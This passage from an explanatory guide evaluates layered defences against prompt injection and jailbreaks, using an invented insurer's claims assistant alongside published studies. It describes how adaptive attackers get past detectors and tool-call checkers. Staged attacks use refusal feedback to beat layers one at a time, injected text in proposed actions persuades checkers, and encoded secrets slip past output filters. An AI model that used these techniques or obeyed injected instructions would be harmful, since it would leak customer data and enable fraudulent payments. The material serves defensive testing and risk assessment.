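| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent cut the success rate of the standard attack to about a sixth, which is good evidence that it stops known attacks. The adaptive result is much weaker evidence because the test used only one hand-written attack template on one open-weight model, and the attacker did not revise the template after failures. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise also made the instruction less forceful, so the agent was less likely to follow it.

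A real attacker who found the disguise less effective would go back to the standard attack. Choosing the more effective attack for each application would give an average of 4.8%, so 2.6% underestimates the residual bypass rate even for these two attacks. The averages also include the workspace application, where the agent ignored every injection even with no defence. For banking and Slack alone, Progent lowers the average from about 39% to 6% under the standard attack and 4% under the adaptive one.

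The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same tasks, so they do not show how well Progent would do on other tasks. Progent's developers had reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2% for their adaptive attacks on a GPT-4o agent. The agreement between the two sets of results is mildly reassuring, although neither comes from an attacker as persistent as the one Nasr and colleagues used against model-based defences. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, and they describe their results as preliminary. They say the next attack to test is one that uses only permitted actions.

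With Progent, the agent running on this small model completed less than half as many Slack tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. A more capable model might write better rules and lose fewer tasks, but the test does not show this.

### Choosing controls for the claims assistant

The insurer's reviewer starts with email and web requests, the two ways customer records could leave, and then turns to payments. To estimate the burden of each control, he replays a week of the assistant's ordinary work, including 2,400 outgoing emails, 1,500 web pages and 1,000 payments.

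| Compensating control | What it limits | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient allowlist: email goes only to verified addresses on the current claim; anything else waits for a handler | Sending records to strangers | 120 emails a week wait, taking about four hours of staff time |
| Web allowlist: the assistant opens only fixed addresses on approved sites | Sending data out in web requests | It can no longer open 270 of the 1,500 pages, including many links from garages |
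| Retrieval limited to the current claim | The number of records a hijacked assistant can read | It can no longer compare a garage's estimate with other customers' claims |
| Payment screen filled in by code, with any change of bank account highlighted | False payments that look routine | An extra 30 seconds per payment, or about eight hours a week |
| Circuit breaker: five refused actions within an hour suspend the assistant and revoke its access | Repeated attempts to find a gap in the rules | A false alarm stops claims work until staff investigate |

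The first three controls serve the detector's main purpose and go beyond what the insurer already had. Ordinary code makes their decisions, so a message that fools a model does not get past them for the same reason. If they work as designed, the worst a hijacked assistant could do with customer records is send one claim's data to someone already on that claim. That could still be serious if a fraudster had registered as the garage, so the insurer also starts checking new garages by telephone before staff verify their addresses.

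The reviewer rejects several alternatives. Approving every outgoing email would take the handlers 40 hours a week at one minute each, and they would soon stop reading the emails. A second detector might fail on the same messages as the first. CaMeL would give stronger protection but would require rebuilding the assistant. The insurer might reconsider it if a vendor offered a tested version.

None of these controls prevents an injected email from causing the system to send a wrong answer to a legitimate recipient. The handlers can correct some mistakes later, but the insurer has to treat this harm as one that no control compensates for.

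For each control, the reviewer fills in a form based on the PCI Security Standards Council's worksheet. The form records the constraint that makes the control necessary, the control itself, its objective, the additional risk, and how the control is tested and maintained. Maintenance matters most for the recipient allowlist, because staff have to remove a garage's address when its work on a claim ends.

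The reviewer should not test these controls, since he chose them. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* bars assessors from assessing any control they helped to design or implement. The insurer therefore gives the test to the specialists who attacked the detector.

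## How much protection do several layers give together?

An injected email has to get past both the input detector and the tool-call checker before the claims assistant does any harm. The insurer's testers have already measured the detector alone, and they now measure the checker alone. They switch the detector off, keep the easily fooled replacement model, and give the specialists the same 80 scenarios, goals and message budget. The specialists get past the checker in 16 scenarios (20%), compared with 24 (30%) for the detector. These counts have not been corrected for the grader's mistakes. The insurer and all its figures are invented.

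### Multiplying the rates

An attack that gets past both controls must pass the first and then also pass the second:

joint bypass rate = first control's bypass rate × second control's bypass rate among the attacks that passed the first

The checker misses 20% of all attacks, but it may miss a different share of those that get past the detector. If getting past the detector makes an attack neither more nor less likely to get past the checker, the two layers' failures are independent, and 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of attacks get past both, or about five of the 80 scenarios. Multiplying the two rates is valid only when the failures are independent.

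A reviewer who does not know how the failures are related can still set limits. Every attack that passes both controls passes each of them, so the joint rate cannot exceed the smaller single rate. The two sets of failures might also not overlap at all, unless the rates add up to more than 100%. Writing b₁ and b₂ for the two single rates:

larger of 0 and (b₁ + b₂ − 1) ≤ joint bypass rate ≤ smaller of b₁ and b₂

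For the insurer, the limits are 0% and 20%, and the two separate tests don't make 6% more likely than any other value in that range.

Independence is rarer than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, analysed pairs of systems that detect network intrusions. Two such systems may fail independently on each particular attack and still fail together more often than multiplication predicts, because some attacks are harder for both:

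joint bypass rate = b₁ × b₂ + covariance of the two controls' chances of failure across attacks

Suppose half of all injections are crude and half are well disguised. The detector misses 5% of the crude ones and 55% of the disguised ones, which averages 30%. The checker misses 2% and 38%, which averages 20%. Multiplying the miss rates within each half and then averaging gives a joint miss rate of 10.5%, whereas multiplying the two averages gives 6%. The covariance between the miss rates accounts for the 4.5 percentage point difference. The covariance can be negative if each control is strong where the other is weak.

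Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring each control separately for each type of attack. The detector failed in 6 of the 40 email scenarios and 18 of the 40 web-page scenarios, and the checker failed in 7 and 9. Both controls could have failed together in at most 6 email scenarios and 9 web-page scenarios, which lowers the upper limit on joint failures only from 16 scenarios to 15. If the checker had instead failed in 12 email scenarios and 4 web-page scenarios, the limit would have been 10, because each control would have caught many of the attacks the other missed.

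### Attacking the layers together

These limits apply to a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attacker writes new ones for the system he is attacking. The testers first replay the 24 messages that beat the detector, with the checker switched on. The checker stops 22 of them, so only 2.5% of the attacks get past both layers, which is even lower than the rate expected if the layers failed independently. But the specialists wrote those messages without considering the checker, so this rate doesn't measure protection against an adaptive attacker.

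The specialists then attack both controls at once, with full details of each and 100 new messages per scenario. They succeed in 14 of 80 scenarios, or 17.5% (95% interval about 11% to 27%), nearly three times the 6% predicted by multiplication. All 14 are among the 24 in which they had beaten the detector alone, so the checker's bypass rate in those scenarios is 14 ÷ 24, or 58%. Most of the successful messages request something close to the handler's task, so the detector classifies the text as harmless and the checker classifies the action as relevant.

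Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- Do the same scenarios turn out to be vulnerable when attackers target each control separately?
- Does the same message get past both controls?
- Can attackers get past the assembled system?

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested jailbreak safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, older model with weak safety training, using an automated attacker that knew the defences. The best of six safeguards let through 65% of harmful requests on its own, and all six together let through 57%, so adding the other five reduced the attacker's success rate by only 8 percentage points. When the attacker targeted each safeguard separately, it beat all six on just 47% of requests. One likely reason this figure is lower than 57% is that each search involves luck, so requiring six separate searches to succeed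 on the same request undercounts the vulnerable requests. They also tested four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

The insurer next adds the recipient allowlist, which lets the assistant email only verified addresses on the current claim. The testers leave the other compensating controls off to measure the allowlist's effect alone. In 11 of the 14 successful attacks, the assistant had emailed customer data to a stranger, and the allowlist blocks all 11. The remaining three are false payments.

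This replay is another static test. Once the specialists know about the allowlist, they succeed in seven scenarios. In three, they still get a false payment into the queue, and in the other four they get the assistant to send customer data out in a web request.

| Controls switched on | What the attackers adapted to | Scenarios with a success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Detector | 24 of 80 | 30% |
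| Checker | Checker | 16 of 80 | 20% |
| Detector and checker | Both | 14 of 80 | 17.5% |
| Detector, checker and allowlist | Detector and checker only | 3 of 80 | 3.8% |
| Detector, checker and allowlist | All three | 7 of 80 | 8.8% |

The allowlist still halves the joint rate against attackers who know about it. No email reached a stranger in either test. The seven attacks that still succeeded used the two routes that the web allowlist and the new payment screen are meant to limit.

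### Why failures coincide

Controls that reach their decisions in similar ways tend to miss the same attacks. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 text-matching rules and several language models acting as judges on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Only 7 actions, or 1.3%, got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. If the misses of two judges that each missed 10.5% were also independent, about 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 29 did, or 5.2%.

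Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint rate) ÷ ln(√(b₁ × b₂))

Two fully independent controls score 2. Pairs of judges scored about 1.2 to 1.6, and the rules paired with a judge scored about 1.8 to 2.1. The insurer's detector and checker, which are both trained models, score 1.24.

Yang's test had no adaptive attacker, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. An independent control can also be weak. The same rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a collection about cloud systems, which the rules did not cover. Adding rules for such systems cut the overall miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but caught no more of the actions that three judges had all missed. A control's own score is therefore a poor measure of how much protection it adds to other layers.

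How testers count referrals can also change the measured miss rate. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as caught and 9.8% if they did not. A referral protects the organisation only if somebody reads it and decides correctly.

Shared training is one plausible reason why models fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, more often give the same answer when both are wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and the paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause. Forecasting differs from spotting attacks, but Yang similarly found that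 an OpenAI judge and a DeepSeek judge together were worth only 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

The insurer has now learned that its checker runs on the same rented model as the assistant. Moving the checker to another developer's model would reduce the risk from a shared backdoor, but the insurer should not expect the two models to fail independently.

Controls may also fail together because they receive the same input. Littlewood and Strigini note that this alone can produce correlated failures, even when separate teams built the systems. The insurer's checker does not read the incoming email, but it reads the action the assistant proposes. A hijacked assistant can write text into that action to persuade the checker, so the attacker can reach both controls.

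Some of the overlap may come from the target model. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguards, and the successes in separate runs had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. It was easier to get the model to answer some harmful requests than others, regardless of the safeguards.

Feedback can help an attacker defeat the layers one at a time. Suppose a message needs one feature to pass the detector and another to pass the checker, and a random variation has a 1 in 100 chance of supplying each. An attacker who learns only that the whole attack failed needs about 10,000 attempts on average. If the responses show which control blocked the message, the attacker can find the first feature, keep it and then look for the second, for a total of about 200 attempts. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found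 that attacks built in stages can often defeat layered safeguards that had withstood other attacks.

Promptfoo's *Staged LLM Pipeline Attack* advises developers to make refusals look the same whichever component is responsible, and to consider what attackers could learn from response times. At the insurer, an email that the detector holds back gets no reply, while one that leads to a blocked action gets an apology, so outsiders can tell which component stopped them. The insurer can fix this easily, but the fix would not stop an attacker who has bought the detector and can work out in private how to get past it.

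Finally, two controls can fail together because the same person, account or server runs both. Different teams own the insurer's detector and checker, but both programs run in the same cloud account as the allowlist code. Somebody who stole that account's password could switch off all three. Tests with injected messages would not reveal this, so the reviewer has to look for it in the inventory.

### The April 2026 test of layered defences

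Deep and colleagues provide the most direct published comparison of single and combined defences for secrets in a system prompt. They ran an automated attacker against each single defence until a response scored at least 0.9, roughly the score for revealing all three secrets, or until the attacker had completed 500 rounds of ten attacks.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input with patterns and a language model | 0.9 or higher by round 39 |
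| Security rules in the system prompt | 0.9 or higher by round 49 |
| Tags around the user's text | 0.9 or higher by round 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 0.9 or higher by round 247 |
| Sandwich: security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 0.9 or higher by round 277 |
| All of the above together | Highest score 0.10 in 500 rounds |
| Output filter alone | No leaks in 500 rounds |
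| Output filter with all the others | No leaks in 500 rounds |

The 15,000 attacks without a leak were all against the two set-ups with an output filter. The combination without the filter leaked 23 times, but it kept all three secrets safe for almost twice as many rounds as the best single defence of this kind did.

That is good evidence for layering, especially as the defending and screening models were both Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it comes from one campaign. Defences tested alone had typically leaked little for many rounds before the score jumped to 0.9 or higher in one round, so a low score at round 500 does not rule out a similar jump by round 600. The test also cannot show whether the other defences add anything to the output filter, because the filter alone had no leaks.

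The sandwich defence shows how misleading a short test can be. Over 25 rounds, it leaked in 0.4% of attacks, with a highest score of 0.05. Over 277 rounds, it leaked in 3.8%, with a highest score of 0.95. A vendor could easily dismiss the first result, one leak in 250 attacks, as a minor lapse.

A model's own resistance can also slow an attacker. With only their standard safety settings on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 disclosed everything within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score. Each model attacked itself, so the difference may partly reflect the attackers' abilities.

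Filtering the output was unusually easy because the defender knew the exact secrets in advance, every response passed through one point, and no legitimate response needed to contain the secrets. Ordinary code could therefore search each response for a short list of strings.

Even so, such a filter misses a secret that the model has encoded or spelled out letter by letter. The attacker had little reason to try this, because the scoring that guided it would also have missed such a secret. The safest option is to keep secrets out of the prompt, which Deep and colleagues also recommend.

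The insurer could not protect customer records with such a filter. A garage needs to see the customer's name, the car and the cost of the repair, but sending the same details to a stranger would be a leak. The filter would have to judge who should receive what. The recipient allowlist works better because it checks recipients against a list of permitted addresses, which the insurer can write in advance.

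### Is another detector worth adding?

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives the standard advice to use several independent controls, so that each covers the others' failures. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) adds that layering favours the defender, because an attacker has to get through every layer in their path. A small test by the developer of the detection tool in *Beyond Pattern Matching* supports this. An attack designed to evade one of the tool's detectors got past it 20 times out of 20, but the full set of detectors caught all 20 attempts. But nobody had adapted the attack to the full set, so the result is comparable to the insurer's replay, in which the checker stopped 22 of 24 messages.

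When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested pairs of safeguards, the second added no measurable protection against an attacker who adapted to both. Their strongest safeguard, a separate model that classifies prompts and responses, cut attack success from 74% to 3% by itself. Adding six more safeguards lowered it to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The two views mostly concern different attackers. Within 10 messages, the insurer's specialists beat the detector alone in 6 of 80 scenarios, and the detector and checker together in 1. Within 100 messages, the figures were 24 and 14. The checker therefore prevented most of the quick successes, but fewer than half of the total within 100 messages. It is useful against people who send a few injected emails and move on, and the extra attempts it forces others to make give staff more chances to notice an attack. Against a determined attacker,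 the insurer gains more from a control that works on a different basis, such as the allowlist.

Each added layer also blocks some legitimate work, and the amount is as hard to predict from separate tests as the added protection. With no safeguards, Vicuna failed to answer 8% of a set of harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that when the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of the requests were refused with at least one of them. The system with all seven refused 83%, partly because some safeguards changed the prompt or the way the model answered. The insurer's layers block far less legitimate work. The assistant completed 178 of 200 ordinary tasks with the detector alone and completes 173 with the checker added.

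## When is the remaining risk acceptable?

With the detector, the checker and the recipient allowlist switched on, the specialists still succeeded in 7 of 80 scenarios. To decide whether to keep using the assistant, the insurer needs a limit on how many such successes it will accept. Its managers should set that limit before the final test, so that they cannot adjust it to fit the result.

### Five steps from evidence to decision

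Developers face a similar decision when their models could help somebody plan a serious crime. For them, the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer turns a usage rule, such as a ban on cyberattacks, into a statement of what the safeguards must prevent, and specifies which attackers it has in mind.
2. **Plan the safeguards.** The developer lists those it will use in the deployed system.
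3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red-team results, static tests and automated attacks. Outsiders should gather or assess some of it.
4. **Plan regular reassessment.** Safeguards that are strong enough at launch may not remain so as new jailbreaks appear.
5. **Judge whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification and shares it with outsiders for criticism.

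The institute divides safeguards into three classes. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of a system, access safeguards keep attackers away from the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. The insurer's detector, checker and allowlists are system safeguards. Its telephone check on new garages is an access safeguard, and rerunning known attacks after each detector update is a maintenance safeguard.

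The insurer's managers write three requirements, each of which must hold even if an attacker has hijacked the model:

- No customer data reaches anyone outside the claim that the handler is working on.
- False payments cost the insurer no more than £10,000 a year.
- Staff can correct any wrong answer before the insurer settles the claim.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

Testers measure a bypass rate by fixing the attacker's resources and counting the successes. They can instead fix the goal and measure the resources an attacker needs to reach it. For jailbreaks, the goal is usually a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a subject. Someone planning a complicated crime would need answers to many questions, so a method that works for only one of them is much less useful.

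The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The institute compared two models, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known method, but needed more than seven hours to break the second because that required developing a new method. If somebody published the new method, the next attacker might also need only minutes to break the second model.

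The effort needed to break a model's safeguards also varies with the subject and the kind of access. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, Davies puts it at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and says open-weight models are 15 times easier to break. The institute cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use.

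The institute continued to find universal jailbreaks in 2026. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's testers took six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from verifying the final version. A reviewer in that position should record the fix as untested.

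FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measures attackers' effort in dollars. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model Safeguards* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks, which FAR.AI built from publicly documented techniques, on each of four models. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so finding one with this method would cost more than $14,200. A more inventive attacker might find one for less.

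### Thousands of hours against one defence

Anthropic has published some of the largest effort-based tests. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen prompts and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model generates their training examples from a written set of rules, or constitution, about permitted and forbidden content.

For the first test in *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated. They explained the system's design and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that obtained answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, although nine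 answered more than six.

One reported attack seemed to succeed because a fault let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Real attackers could have used that fault too, which is a good reason to test the deployed system as well as the classifier.

The version that red-teamers attacked for thousands of hours refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was not practical to deploy. An improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked more than 95% of a set of prepared attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But red-teamers had not targeted the improved version, so their work was evidence about the earlier one.

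*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested versions that customers could use. Here, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
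| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier that refers suspicious cases to a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

In the production version, a simple classifier monitors the guarded model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to a second classifier. This version adds only 3.5% as much computation as the first system in the table adds. The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, but would produce at most one about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payments during the series of tests.

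The one successful attack on the production version took 30 hours to find, but the participants spent about 1,736 hours in total. A report on effort should include both figures, because the 30 hours leaves out the time spent by everyone who failed, and the total alone could suggest that no individual could succeed quickly.

The result of a bounty programme also depends on who takes part. Participants found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and substantial effort.

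### An example safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case, one based on the model's inability to cause harm and the other based on controls. A developer needs the second kind once a model has dangerous abilities.

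Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could use measured effort to estimate risk. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and red-teamers record how long they take to get each one answered. The developer adds the time that users would lose to account bans, then calculates the annual risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

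Here *a* is the number of serious attempts at the crime each year, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The added risk is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk without any assistant.

The safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If an attacker makes *Q* requests per week and needs *E(r)* weeks to evade the safeguards for *r* requests, then:

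p(r/Q + E(r)) with safeguards = p(r/Q) without safeguards

Suppose, using invented figures, that attackers attempt a crime 20 times a year, spending 12 weeks on each attempt. The chance of success is 1% without an assistant and 10% with an unprotected one. The safeguards take up half of the attacker's time, so 12 weeks with the protected assistant achieve as much as six with the unprotected one, enough for a 3% chance of success. The unprotected assistant would add 20 × (10% − 1%) = 1.8 successful crimes a year, and the protected one would add 20 × (3% − 1%) = 0.4. If the developer's threshold is 0.5 additional crimes a year, it may deploy the protected assistant.

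The red team continues testing after launch, and the developer forecasts the risk one month ahead. The developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the forecast risk crosses the threshold. Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so responding within one month would be fast enough.

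### The weakest assumptions

The number of attempts is hard to know. In the invented example, 30 attempts a year instead of 20 would raise the added risk from 0.4 to 0.6, and the developer could no longer deploy. Clymer and colleagues describe their own model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Developers can choose cautious values, but overly cautious ones may cause repeated false alarms and restrict a safe product.

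The simulation also keeps the number of attempts the same after a jailbreak becomes public, but a public jailbreak could attract people who would not otherwise have tried. In the example, a jailbreak that made evasion effortless would raise the added risk to 1.8, or to 3.6 if it also doubled the number of attempts.

A response time of a month is enough only for crimes that unfold slowly, and Clymer and colleagues leave faster ones as an open question. At the insurer, a hijacked assistant could email a customer's record to a stranger within seconds, so a plan to respond later would not meet the first requirement.

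Another assumption is that the red-teamers are more skilled on average than the novices they represent. This is probably true, but a novice can copy a method from the best attacker in the world. In the safety case, red-teamers can search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them, which partly addresses this problem. They would still miss a method that experts shared only in private.

The baseline can also hide risk. If a rival's poorly protected model already gives attackers a 10% chance of success, a developer could calculate that its own assistant adds no risk. Every developer could reach the same conclusion while the total risk stayed high. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm compared with conventional tools, which avoids this problem. The AI Security Institute made such a comparison with non-experts who wrote laboratory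 protocols for recovering viruses. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI models as with the internet alone (interval 2.8 to 7.9), although writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out.

Given these uncertainties, the model is more useful for finding which assumptions could change the decision than for estimating risk precisely.

### Accept, restrict, compensate or withdraw

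An organisation has four possible decisions, and it can make a different one for each kind of harm.

| Decision | What the organisation does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Leaves the system as it is and bears the remaining risk | The estimated harm is within the limit |
| Restrict | Reduces what the system may do or who may use it | A smaller role would bring the harm within the limit |
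| Compensate | Adds a control that limits the harm, then tests it | The organisation needs the function and can contain an attack |
| Withdraw | Switches off the system or one of its functions | No tested control brings a serious harm within the limit |

The reviewer should recommend a decision but not make it. The decision belongs to someone who has the authority to switch the system off and who will answer for the losses. The larger the possible losses, the more senior that person should be. The team that built the system is a poor choice because it has a stake in keeping the system running. The insurer's customers would suffer most from a leak and have no say in the decision, so the managers should consider the harm to customers as well as the company's own costs.

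The record of a decision to accept the remaining risk should include a reason, an owner and an expiry date. The reason should cover the requirement, the test results and anything that remains unknown. The owner should be a named person rather than a department, so that someone is responsible for noticing when circumstances change. The record should also include what will happen if nobody renews the decision by the expiry date, because otherwise the system will probably carry on as before.

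### When to test again

Some events should trigger a new test before the expiry date.

| Trigger | Why the old result may not apply | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the assistant's model, the detector or the checker | The new version may respond differently to the same text | Repeats the harmless probes, the known attacks and an automated adaptive search |
| A new tool or data source | It may create a path that no control covers | Traces the new paths and has specialists attack them |
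| A stronger attacker model that the public can use | The same controls face a more capable attacker | Runs the saved scenarios with the new model as the attacker |
| An incident at the insurer or a similar company | A real attacker may have found something the testers missed | Reproduces the attack and looks for the same weakness elsewhere |

Events in December 2026 illustrate the third trigger. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the AI Security Institute had expected its new simulated company network to withstand every model released that year. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis done before 2026 as out of date.

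The institute's result is a good reason to check whether the insurer's bypass rate has risen. It does not show that the rate has risen, because the institute tested the models without the safeguards in the public versions, and hacking a network is different from getting an email past a detector.

### Do worst-case tests overstate ordinary losses?

The insurer's claims manager objects that the tests are unrealistic, because few outsiders know as much about the controls as the specialists did. Most people who email the claims address want their car repaired, and public databases contain few clear cases of prompt injection. If the insurer planned for the most skilled attackers everywhere, it would spend money and lose useful functions to prevent attacks that may never happen.

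The security team replies that one skilled attacker can supply many unskilled ones. Suppose a specialist spends 40 hours finding a working message and then shares it with 49 other people. The 50 attackers have spent an average of 48 minutes each, and 49 of them needed no skill. Published results make this plausible. The institute and FAR.AI both broke models with publicly known methods, and one group of similar injections in the Gray Swan competition worked against nine models.

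The claims manager is right that a bypass rate does not predict annual losses, but his argument is weakest for attacks that are easy to reuse. The insurer can test for these by having the specialists change the names, claim numbers and wording in each successful message and try it again in other scenarios. If the message still works, the insurer should assume that many people could use it. If it works only in one scenario, the effort needed to find it gives some protection.

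The right test also depends on the kind of harm. The insurer can recover from a few small false payments, so it can reasonably judge that risk by estimating ordinary losses. It should use the worst-case test for the risk of exposing a customer's record, because it cannot get the record back once a stranger has it.

### The claims assistant's final test

The insurer switches on all the compensating controls and extends the detector to attachments and customer records. It also moves the allowlist code to a separate cloud account, so that one stolen password can no longer switch off every control. The specialists then attack the whole system in 120 scenarios, the original 80 plus 40 new ones that start from attachments or customer records. They keep the easily fooled replacement model because nobody has tested the provider's hardened model against an adaptive attacker, so the result doesn't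 count any protection the hardening might provide.

The insurer has two kinds of evidence that customer data never reaches anyone outside the insurance claim. No attack succeeded in 120 test scenarios, so the upper bound on these attackers' success rate is about 2.5%. The stronger evidence comes from the rules themselves. A reviewer reads the code, and a short program proposes 500 forbidden emails and web requests, all of which the code refuses. A fraudster who has registered as a garage could still obtain data about that one claim, but the managers accept this risk because staff now telephone new garages.

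The specialists get a false payment into the approval queue in 6 of the 120 scenarios. To test whether handlers would notice, the insurer adds 40 similar test payments to the queue over ten weeks, blocked so that no money is sent. Handlers release four of them, or 10% (95% interval about 4% to 23%). The managers limit each payment prepared by the assistant to £2,000. They expect about two false payments a year, apart from the tests. Even with 20 a year and a release rate of 23%, the expected loss would be at most 20 × 0.23 × £2,000 = £9,200 a year. The insurer keeps adding test payments to check that handlers stay alert.

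The specialists can still make the assistant give wrong answers. A handler now reads the correspondence before settling each claim, so the managers accept this risk as well. The reviewer writes the finding in five lines:

1. **Result:** In 120 scenarios with up to 100 messages each, specialists sent no customer data outside the claim but got false payments into the queue in six.
2. **Decision:** Keep the assistant, with email and web requests limited to approved addresses and payments limited to £2,000.
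3. **Reason:** Code enforces the limits on customer data, estimated payment losses are below £10,000 a year, and staff can correct wrong answers.
4. **Owner:** The operations director, who can switch the assistant off.
5. **Expiry:** 30 June 2027, or the first retest trigger if that comes sooner; without a renewal, the assistant may only draft emails for handlers to send.
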